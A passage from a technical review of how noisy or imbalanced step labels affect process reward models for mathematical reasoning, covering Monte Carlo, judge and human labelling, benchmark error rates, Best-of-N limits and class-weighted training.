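The overall noise ratio was 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ding and colleagues treat a solution's label as clean only if it locates the first error exactly where the experts did, or correctly finds no error. If the real error is at step 7 and the method records it at step 8, the whole solution counts as noisy even though the labels for steps 1 to 6 are right. The ratios therefore do not mean that half of all step labels were wrong.

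Xie and colleagues compared individual step labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. They tried seven completers and used the lenient hard rule:

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 |
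| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 |

Xie and colleagues report that between 33% and 39% of the automatic labels disagreed with the human ones. Larger completers did not solve the problem, since the general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters was less accurate than the mathematical models with 1.5 billion. The disagreement also persisted when the researchers changed the number of rollouts.

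These accuracies are low even for an imbalanced dataset. If 73.1% of the test steps had positive labels, as in PRM800K overall, labelling every step as correct would give an accuracy of 0.731. With that mix, wrong steps labelled correct could account for at most 26.9 percentage points of error. An accuracy of 0.61 means 39 points of error, so at least 12 points would have to come from correct steps labelled wrong.

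Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of self-correction directly. They used a language model to find successful rollouts that had explicitly revised the step in question, and counted those rollouts as failures. Accuracy rose for all seven completers, but never above 0.71. This suggests that repaired mistakes cause some of the noise, but much of it remains unexplained.

### Right answers from flawed steps

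A rollout can also reach the right answer without correcting any mistakes. Two mistakes may cancel out, or the model may state a correct answer that its reasoning doesn't support. Because Monte Carlo labelling checks only final answers, it counts these rollouts as successes.

Zhang and colleagues checked how often solutions with correct answers contain reasoning errors. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem in four test sets, then randomly selected some of those with correct answers and inspected every step by hand. A substantial share contained errors, and the share increased with the difficulty of the test set, from GSM8K to Omni-MATH.

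ProcessBench has the same pattern. It contains 521 solutions with a correct answer but a flawed step (7 from GSM8K, 94 from MATH, 161 from OlympiadBench and 259 from Omni-MATH). Half of its 3,400 solutions have correct answers, and about 31% of that half contain an error. The solutions came from twelve older open-source models working on a deliberately difficult mix of problems, so this rate would not apply directly to newer models.

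Any method that infers the quality of steps from final answers can miss flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Ding and colleagues saved computation by treating solutions with correct answers as fully correct, without rollouts, if the model usually solved the problem. They acknowledge that errors in such solutions go undetected. Full Monte Carlo labelling would often miss them too, because the solution itself is a continuation from the flawed step to the right answer.

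### What judge models miss

A judge model evaluates the step itself, so a lucky continuation cannot affect its label. Its accuracy depends on its mathematical ability. Zhang and colleagues report these ProcessBench results for language models prompted as judges. The first number in each cell is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge found the first error, and the second is the percentage of error-free solutions that it marked as correct.

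| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 / 96.9 | 43.3 / 83.2 | 31.0 / 94.1 | 28.2 / 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 91.2 | 54.4 / 76.6 | 45.8 / 58.4 | 45.2 / 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 / 95.3 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 61.4 / 54.6 | 55.7 / 68.0 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 |

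Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues used to label their training data, accepted over 90% of error-free solutions in every set. It correctly located the error in 62.8% of flawed solutions in the easiest set, but in only 36.6% in the hardest, Omni-MATH. Its mistakes therefore lean towards accepting flawed solutions. It did not necessarily accept all of the other 63.4% in Omni-MATH, because naming the wrong step also counts as a failure.

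QwQ-32B-Preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, found many more errors than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but passed only 54.6% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions. Using it as the judge instead would give a dataset with fewer missed errors but more correct steps labelled as wrong.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides results for individual steps. The team collected 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems from three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps and judged 58% correct. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

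On these steps, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracies on correct and wrong steps had an average (balanced accuracy) of 56.0% and a harmonic mean of 26.4%. These figures imply that it passed about 97% of correct steps and caught only 15% of wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker judges generally marked nearly every step as correct.

A judge that rarely rejects anything can still produce poor negative labels when wrong steps are scarce. Suppose a judge with these two accuracies labels 1,000 steps, of which 880 are correct and 120 wrong. It would reject about 26 correct steps and 18 wrong ones, so fewer than half of its negative labels would be right. Most of its positive labels would be right because most steps are correct.

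*VersaPRM* (2025) found a milder version of this imbalance in practice. It used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge to label solutions in many subjects. The judge reasoned through each step before naming the first error. Manual checks confirmed its labels for 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those in which it had found an error. The negative labels were therefore less reliable, even though such judges are usually lenient.

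### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

Stronger models are much better at judging steps. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% and a harmonic mean of 85.8%, which implies an accuracy of about 94% on one class of steps and 79% on the other. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro detects flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Its verdicts had an F1 of 0.90 against human experts' verdicts. The model judged whole solutions, so the test doesn't show how accurately it can locate an error.

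More recent evidence suggests that strong judges can still lean towards accepting answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared how GPT-5.5 and a strict automatic grader that uses no language model graded the final answers of 997 responses. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses (12.7%) that the strict grader rejected, and rejected one that the strict grader accepted.

Not all 127 were mistakes by GPT-5.5, since a strict grader can also reject a correct answer. In nine of the disputed cases, the response had no final answer in the required box. Eight of those were errors by GPT-5.5, which had given credit to responses that stopped in the middle of their reasoning. The rate of one-sided disagreement was 17.9% on problems from the NuminaMath collection and 0.7% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

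Judges are also less consistent when the standard for a good step is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering a question. In a human check of 50 solutions, 84% of the step labels matched the human judgment. Agreement with a frontier model's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for search steps and 0.12 for reasoning steps.

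The figure for reasoning steps is low because the judges had to decide whether each step provided useful new information, which is more subjective than whether an equation is valid. Reasoning steps also made up only 10% of the comparison. The result is more a warning about unclear labelling criteria than a measure of how well strong models check mathematics.

### Errors in human labels

Human labels also contain errors, although published figures usually measure annotator disagreement or the amount of discarded data. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes high agreement on step labels as hard to achieve. The solutions discarded from ProcessBench are an example of this difficulty.

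In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, annotators looked for the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Two annotators labelled each solution in a 20% subset, which allowed the team to identify annotators who often disagreed with others. Removing their work, along with problems that annotators had called ambiguous, cut the dataset by about 20%, to 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Some of the discarded labels were probably correct, so the share removed is not an error rate.

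Before the main phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues required every labeller to answer 30 quality-control questions. For each question, the researchers marked all the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, accepting that a solution could have more than one defensible first error.

Because of this uncertainty, some of the disagreements that Xie and colleagues counted as Monte Carlo errors may be human errors or borderline cases. The ProcessBench labels that Ding and colleagues used are more reliable, because ProcessBench leaves out solutions the experts could not agree on. Those solutions may have been among the hardest to label, so the noise ratios of 52% and 56% could be too low for a more typical set of problems.

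Careful human labelling is possible even for very difficult mathematics, but it is slow. Pandit and colleagues had their annotators' work reviewed three times, and the project took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes for each of its 1,860 steps.

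## Do trained classifiers accept flawed steps, and what does it cost?

Many trained step classifiers accept most wrong steps, while a few reject a large share of the correct ones. PRMBench, which labels every step, provides the most direct evidence.

### Error rates on PRMBench

The table combines measurements from Agrawal et al. and Song et al. The last column is balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a classifier that guesses at random or accepts everything.

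| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 63.8% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.0% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
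| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted as a judge | 89.0% | 49.8% | 69.4% |

Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025, accepts 69.3% of wrong steps. Its developers trained it only on solutions for which Monte Carlo and judge labels agreed, so cleaner labels did not prevent this. Of the steps it accepts, 89.4% are correct, which is only slightly better than accepting every step, because about 84% of the steps in PRMBench are correct.

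GenPRM-7B, which writes an analysis before each verdict, errs in the opposite direction and rejects nearly half of all correct steps. Its average is almost the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's, so by this measure the two distinguish correct from flawed steps about equally well, though GenPRM-7B is much stricter.

A model can appear more or less strict depending on how researchers run it. Agrawal and colleagues report an overall PRMScore of 50.5 for GenPRM-7B, while *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 67.4. Song and colleagues list Skywork's 7B classifier at 65.1 in their main results but at 36.2 beside the two rates shown above. Song and colleagues apply a separate threshold to each model, and a different threshold or prompt could explain gaps of this size.

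### What counts as a wrong step

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's false acceptance rate of 69.3% on PRMBench counts redundant and circular steps as wrong, so it is not necessarily the share of all mistakes that the classifier misses. Judging by Song and colleagues' averages for each category, these two kinds of step make up about 28% of the benchmark's wrong steps. Even if the classifier accepted all of them, it must also have accepted about 58% of the other wrong steps.

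PRMBench also counts wrong steps after the first error. Its 6,051 flawed solutions contain roughly 13,100 wrong steps, so a classifier that flagged the first error in each solution and accepted everything afterwards would have a false acceptance rate of 54%. Zhang and colleagues deleted the steps after the first error from their training data, so their classifier was never trained to score them.

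In one of Song and colleagues' examples of how the scores go wrong, the problem is to multiply four terms of the form 1 + cos(kπ/8), for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. The first seven steps correctly reduce this to a product of squared sines. Steps 8 to 13 then apply the irrelevant formula for a sum of sines, but the solution still ends with the correct answer of 1/8. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong.

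ReasonEval-7B accepted five of those eight steps. It gave 0.74 to step 8, where the solution goes wrong, and only 0.21 to step 4, a valid substitution that the solution depends on, so no threshold could accept step 4 and reject step 8. A classifier trained with Math-Shepherd's method accepted seven of the eight. Some PRMBench labels are also debatable. In this example, step 9 only states the sum formula, which is a true identity.

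Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B and the Math-Shepherd classifier detect errors better the later they occur, while proprietary language models are about equally accurate wherever the error occurs. This would happen if the classifiers had learned that late steps are more often wrong. Late errors may also be easier to detect because there is more earlier text for them to contradict.

### How the label source changes the errors

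Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench. Each cell shows the percentage of first errors found, then the percentage of error-free solutions passed.

| Training labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 | 28.9 |
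| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 860,000 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |

The classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels passes more than 93% of error-free solutions in every set, but on Omni-MATH it finds only one error in 25. The classifier trained on judge labels has the same fault to a lesser degree, and it is more lenient than the judge itself. On MATH, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct found 46.3% of the errors and passed 93.1% of the error-free solutions, while the classifier trained on its labels found 33.5% and passed 94.8%. The same shift occurs in the other three sets. An excess of positive labels would explain it, but so might the classifier's size, which is a tenth of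 the judge's.

Qwen's Monte Carlo labels produced a different fault. On OlympiadBench, the classifier wrongly rejected 58.7% of the error-free solutions. If its mistakes were independent, a false rejection rate of only 12% per step would produce this result in seven-step solutions, which are about the average length in ProcessBench.

The same premature rejections help explain why the classifier found only 12.7% of the errors, because rejecting a correct early step marks the wrong location. Label noise is a likely cause, since negative labels on correct steps of hard problems would train the classifier to reject difficult reasoning. Too many positive labels would instead have made it accept more steps.

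Ding and colleagues got a similar result on OlympiadBench, even after adjusting their Monte Carlo labels for noise. Their best classifier found 44.2% of the errors but accepted only 47.8% of the error-free solutions.

The classifier trained on PRM800K, the smallest dataset and the one labeled by humans, had the best F1. It also did best on the two Olympiad-level sets, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems.

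### What the comparison cannot separate

Imbalance, label noise, data size and the threshold could each explain part of these differences. Only the judge labels and Qwen's Monte Carlo labels cover the same problems and solutions, and even these differ in more than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues dropped every step after the first negative label, so a method that places the first error earlier leaves fewer steps and a larger share of negative ones.

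Data size is probably not the main factor. When Zhang and colleagues used about 3 million Monte Carlo examples instead of 860,000, mean F1 went from 40.1 to 40.2, and the share of error-free OlympiadBench solutions that the classifier passed fell from 41.3% to 28.0%. The larger dataset drew its solutions from a different mix of models, so this comparison is not perfectly controlled either.

To separate the effects of imbalance and noise, an experiment would have to change either the class ratio or the share of wrong labels while holding the other fixed. Zhang and colleagues changed both when they tested stricter labelling thresholds on the same 3 million examples, because stricter thresholds made negative labels more common but less accurate. Mean F1 fell from 40.2 under the most lenient threshold to 29.5 under the strictest, so a shortage of negative labels cannot have been the only problem.

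Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of the class ratio more directly by further training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, with ordinary cross-entropy. Its false acceptance rate on PRMBench fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. The classifier had already been trained on imbalanced data, so this result does not show how it would perform if trained on balanced data from the start.

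The threshold is harder to rule out as an explanation on ProcessBench than on PRMBench. With a stricter threshold, a classifier catches more errors but also rejects more correct steps before the error, so both ProcessBench accuracies can fall together. Results in *GPRM* suggest that checkers often flag the wrong step. Without access to later steps, a checker located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%.

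Published comparisons do not always set thresholds the same way for every classifier. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the direct correct-or-wrong predictions of three classifiers on ProcessBench. Three others output unbounded or differently scaled scores, so for these it picks the threshold with the highest F1 on the MATH part of the benchmark. This gives those three an advantage, because the threshold is fitted to some of the test data.

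### Flawed steps behind right answers

ProcessBench's 521 solutions with a right answer and a flawed step are a useful test, because a classifier cannot find the error by checking the answer. Zhang and colleagues report how often several classifiers located it:

| Classifier | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | All 521 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
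| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 16.5% |
| Trained on PRM800K | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% | 65.6% |

The last column counts every solution equally. Zhang and colleagues instead average across the four test sets, which gives the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH and raises Skywork-PRM-7B's figure to 27.8%.

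The classifier trained on human labels located errors about as often in flawed MATH solutions with right answers (50.0%) as in all flawed MATH solutions (48.0%). The classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located 9.6% of the errors in flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 18.9% in all flawed solutions. This drop fits the tendency of Monte Carlo labels to miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

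### More recent results

Most of these figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported that GPRM-14B scored 74.6 on PRMBench and had a mean F1 of 75.8 on ProcessBench. On OlympiadBench, it found 70.8% of the errors and accepted 77.4% of the error-free solutions. These two rates are much closer together than they were for most of the earlier classifiers.

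Unlike the usual classifier, GPRM-14B writes an analysis of each step, and its input includes the later steps of the solution and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. To judge a step during a guided search, it needs another model to complete the solution first.

Older models still do better than GPRM-14B on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 in January 2025, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 as a judge. On PRMBench, GPRM-14B does better than o1-mini, which scored 68.8 when Song and colleagues tested it on a sample of 394 items. Three human volunteers scored 83.8 on a different PRMBench sample.

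### The limit on Best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues use a simple model of Best-of-N to show why false acceptances matter. A language model writes N solutions, each of which is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The classifier accepts or rejects each whole solution, with a false acceptance rate a and a false rejection rate b. Best-of-N then picks one of the accepted solutions at random. The probability that the classifier accepts a given solution is:

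$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

The first term covers correct solutions and the second covers flawed ones. The probability that the classifier rejects all N solutions is (1 − q)^N, which approaches zero as N grows. In the limit, the chosen solution therefore always comes from the accepted ones, and the probability that it is correct is:

$$P_\infty = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, tested on PRMBench, accepts flawed steps at a rate of a = 0.693 and rejects correct ones at a rate of b = 0.043. If half of the solutions are correct, these rates limit the chance of choosing a correct solution to about 0.58, however many samples are drawn, compared with 0.50 for choosing at random. Their retraining method changed the rates to a = 0.471 and b = 0.127, which raises the limit to about 0.65.

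Writing the result as odds makes the classifier's contribution clearer:

$$\frac{P_\infty}{1-P_\infty} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-b}{a}$$

The classifier multiplies the odds of a correct choice by (1 − b)/a, which is 1.4 for the original rates and 1.9 for the new ones. On a hard problem that the language model solves 5% of the time, the chance of a correct choice is therefore limited to 7% with the original rates and 9% with the new ones.

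These examples use error rates for steps in place of error rates for solutions. This works if the classifier accepts a solution only when it accepts every step, each flawed solution contains exactly one wrong step, and the classifier's mistakes are independent. A correct solution with n steps then passes with probability (1 − b)^n and a flawed one with probability a(1 − b)^(n−1). Their ratio is still (1 − b)/a, so the limit does not change. If flawed solutions contain several wrong steps, the classifier has more chances to reject them and the limit is higher.

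The number of samples needed to approach the limit does change, because a strict classifier rejects many correct solutions. For ten-step solutions under the same assumptions, with p = 0.5 and a random choice whenever the classifier rejects everything, the probability of a correct choice is:

| Solutions sampled | a = 0.693, b = 0.043 | a = 0.471, b = 0.127 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 57% | 57% |
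| 8 | 58% | 62% |
| No limit | 58% | 65% |

The stricter classifier is better only when there are more than four solutions to choose from. This is what Agrawal and colleagues mean when they say that false rejections slow the search down, while false acceptances limit what it can achieve.

### How far the asymmetry goes

With unlimited samples, false rejections are harmless only if a = 0. Every accepted solution is then correct, and even a classifier that rejects 90% of correct solutions will eventually accept one. If a is above zero, a higher b also lowers the limit. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the limit is 83% if the classifier never rejects a correct solution and 71% if it rejects half of them.

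By the odds formula, a small increase in the false acceptance rate a lowers the odds by (1 − b)/a times as much as an equal increase in the false rejection rate b. This ratio is only 1.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so an extra percentage point of false acceptance lowers the odds only a little more than an extra point of false rejection. If both rates were 10%, the ratio would be 9. The argument for reducing false acceptances first is therefore weakest for the lenient classifiers that prompted it, and becomes stronger as classifiers improve.

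The limit also depends on yes-or-no scores. In practice, Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, and sampling more solutions raises that score. Suppose a classifier scores whole solutions with the same bell curves as the sharp classifier in the earlier example. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts half of all flawed solutions and 98% of correct ones, so the formula gives a limit of 66% for p = 0.5. If Best-of-N picks the highest score instead, the probability of a correct choice approaches 100% as N grows, because the highest scores belong almost entirely to correct solutions.

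Best-of-N accuracy can also fall as N grows, even if the classifier has a low false acceptance rate at its usual threshold. If some rare type of flawed solution scores higher than any correct one, a larger N makes it more likely that such a solution is sampled and selected. Best-of-N accuracy therefore depends on how common flawed solutions are among the top scores.

### Exponential weighting in reinforcement learning

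When a classifier supplies the reward for training a language model, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For a single step, Agrawal and colleagues write the objective as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here y is a possible next step, r(y) is its score, π is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution has a known form:

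$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model multiplies each step's original probability by an exponential function of its score, so small differences in score can have large effects when β is small.

Suppose a correct step and a flawed one are equally likely before training, and β = 0.1. If the classifier scores them 0.85 and 0.80, training makes the correct step e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as likely as the flawed one. If the classifier had scored the flawed step 0.10, the correct step would have become about 1,800 times as likely. False acceptance therefore removes most of the training signal, but training still makes the correct step more likely relative to the flawed one unless the flawed step has the higher score.

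This comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scoring the flawed step 0.2 too high does as much harm as scoring the correct step 0.2 too low. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect. The exponential formula alone therefore does not make false acceptances worse than false rejections.

When there are many possible steps, overrating a flawed step can do more harm than underrating a correct one. Suppose ten steps are equally likely and nine of them score 0.5. If the tenth is flawed but scores 1.0, its probability rises from 10% to 94%, so the model will usually choose it. If the tenth is correct but scores 0, its probability falls almost to zero, but the other nine only rise from 10% to about 11% each, and the model can still choose a correct step if there are some among them.

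These are the exact optima for one step considered alone. Actual training takes many small updates, may stop long before the optimum, and has to account for rewards at later steps.

### Why Best-of-N tests hide the fault

Researchers have often evaluated step classifiers by Best-of-N accuracy, which depends only on final answers. Zhang and colleagues measured it for their classifiers on seven test sets, with eight solutions per problem. The table compares each classifier's average accuracy under three ways of scoring a solution with how well it located flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer. The detection rates are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench.

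| Training labels | Flawed steps located | Best-of-8, product | Best-of-8, minimum | Best-of-8, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 3.8% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 22.2% | 65.9% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Judge | 26.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Human | 38.2% | 64.9% | 65.6% | 64.7% |

With the product rule, which Zhang and colleagues used for their main results, Qwen's Monte Carlo labels rank first, the judge labels second and the human labels third. On error detection, the order of those three is reversed. Zhang and colleagues call the two trends completely opposite, but Math-Shepherd's labels rank last on both measures.

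The reversal also depends on the rule for combining step scores. With the minimum rule, the judge and human labels tie for first and Qwen's Monte Carlo labels come last. Most of the differences are also small. Under the product rule, the four classifiers are within 1.6 percentage points of one another, while their ProcessBench F1 scores range from 28.9 to 56.5.

One reason for the mismatch is that Best-of-N gives a classifier credit for accepting flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Such reasoning is common on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues manually checked solutions with right answers and found errors in 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. If the only solution with the right answer contains a flawed step, a good step classifier rejects it, picks one with a wrong answer and gets no credit.

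Another reason is that a classifier can do well by judging only the answer. Monte Carlo labels encourage this because the last step's label depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is right. That probably explains why the last-step rule works well for classifiers trained on these labels.

For several open-source classifiers, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the last step had the lowest score in the chosen solution. The share was 54.6% for EurusPRM-Stage1 and 44.5% for the original Math-Shepherd classifier, against 17.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B had the lowest share, 9.1%, but a ProcessBench F1 of only 28.4, so a low share does not guarantee that a classifier checks steps well.

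Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model that was not trained to check steps, reached 68.9% Best-of-8 accuracy, almost the same as the 69.3% reached by the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. However, its F1 on ProcessBench was only 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the process reward model.

The final accuracy of guided search may also fail to show that a classifier accepts flawed steps, even though the search relies on step scores. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct propose eight candidates for each step and kept the one with the highest score. Average accuracy was 62.2% with Skywork-PRM-7B and 63.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, although the two classifiers' F1 scores differ by more than 31 points. Taking the most common answer among eight ordinary solutions gave 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the next step that looks best does not always lead to a correct answer,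 and that a search able to backtrack might make better use of the scores.

Song and colleagues compared Best-of-8 accuracy with PRMScore for seven classifiers, using solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a Somers' D of −0.05 on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The Math-Shepherd classifier had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, 47.0, but the second-highest Best-of-8 accuracy, 74.3%. Seven classifiers are too few to establish that the two measures are unrelated in general, and the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues released did well on both Best-of-8 and ProcessBench.

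## Can reweighting, resampling or focal loss correct the imbalance?

Reweighting and resampling can remove a classifier's bias towards accepting steps, but in the ideal case changing the decision threshold would do the same. Focal loss, which concentrates training on steps whose labels the classifier predicts poorly, does not remove the bias in that case. Any improvement in distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones must come from how a real network learns from limited data, and few studies have tested this on step classifiers. All three methods also give mislabelled steps more influence.

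### What a class weight does to the score

Class-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss on every negative step by a weight w. For a group of steps that look alike to the classifier, with a share p of positive labels, the average loss and the ideal score are:

$$L_w(r) = -p\ln r - w(1-p)\ln(1-r), \qquad r^* = \frac{p}{p+w(1-p)}$$

Setting the derivative, −p/r + w(1 − p)/(1 − r), to zero gives the ideal score. Its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln w, so the weight lowers every step's log-odds by the same amount. The weighted score is above 0.5 exactly when p is above w/(1 + w).

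With w = 2.72, that cut-off is 0.73. This weight cancels the offset from a training set with 73.1% positive labels, and a weight of 7.3 does the same for the 88-to-12 mix:

| Unweighted score | Score with w = 2.72 | Score with w = 7.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The steps are in the same order in every column, so AUROC doesn't change. The weight plays the same role as the cost ratio in the threshold formula. Training with w = 3 and a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to ordinary training with a threshold of 0.75.

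Weighted scores are no longer probabilities, which matters when a developer multiplies them. Ten steps that each have a 98% chance of being correct give a product of 0.82 with unweighted scores but only 0.58 with w = 2.72. Weighting therefore increases the penalty on long solutions. The formula p = wr/(1 − r + wr) converts a weighted score r back to a probability p.

### When weighting does more than move the threshold

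The equivalence assumes the classifier can give every group of steps its ideal score. A classifier with limited capacity has to compromise, and the weight can change which compromise has the lowest loss.

Suppose a very simple classifier can use only one of two cues. The narrow cue appears in 30% of wrong steps and 0.1% of correct ones, and the broad cue in 80% of wrong steps and 25% of correct ones. If 88% of steps are correct, the lowest achievable average losses are:

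| Cue | AUROC | Plain cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy, w = 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.650 | 0.289 | 0.579 |
| Broad | 0.775 | 0.298 | 0.533 |

Plain cross-entropy favours the narrow cue, while weighted cross-entropy favours the broad one. Weighting raises AUROC here, which changing the decision threshold cannot do. The narrow cue is still better for someone who can tolerate almost no false rejections.

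A large language model could use both cues, so capacity matters less for it. But it has to learn useful features during training, and the weight affects which steps most influence those features. In the 88-to-12 mix, a weight of 7.3 on incorrect steps reduces the correct steps' share of the gradient at the start of training from 88% to half.

Weighting also makes the result depend more heavily on a few examples, which is a problem when data are limited. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 880 correct steps with weight 1 and 120 wrong steps with weight 7.3, this is about 420, so the weighted estimates are roughly as noisy as if they came from 420 equally weighted steps instead of 1,000.

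### Why the effect can fade in large networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks of several types with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

The effect of reweighting fades when a network is large enough to classify every training example correctly. Training can then push the loss on all the examples towards zero, whatever their weights, so the weights no longer force a trade-off between the classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, based on the kind of decision boundary gradient descent tends to find.

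In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored some of the effect of class weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also restored part of the effect. The effect of a given class weight therefore depends on settings that developers usually choose for other reasons.

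Step classifiers often train too briefly for the effect of class weights to disappear. In *Athena*, for example, Wang and colleagues made only one pass over the data. A class weight should still matter in a run that short, but its effect could differ in a longer one.

### How to choose and apply the weights

The simplest choice is inverse frequency, which makes the total weight of both classes equal. For the 88-to-12 mix, that means w = 7.3. A gentler method counts the effective number of examples, on the reasoning that each new example of a class partly repeats earlier ones. For a class with n examples:

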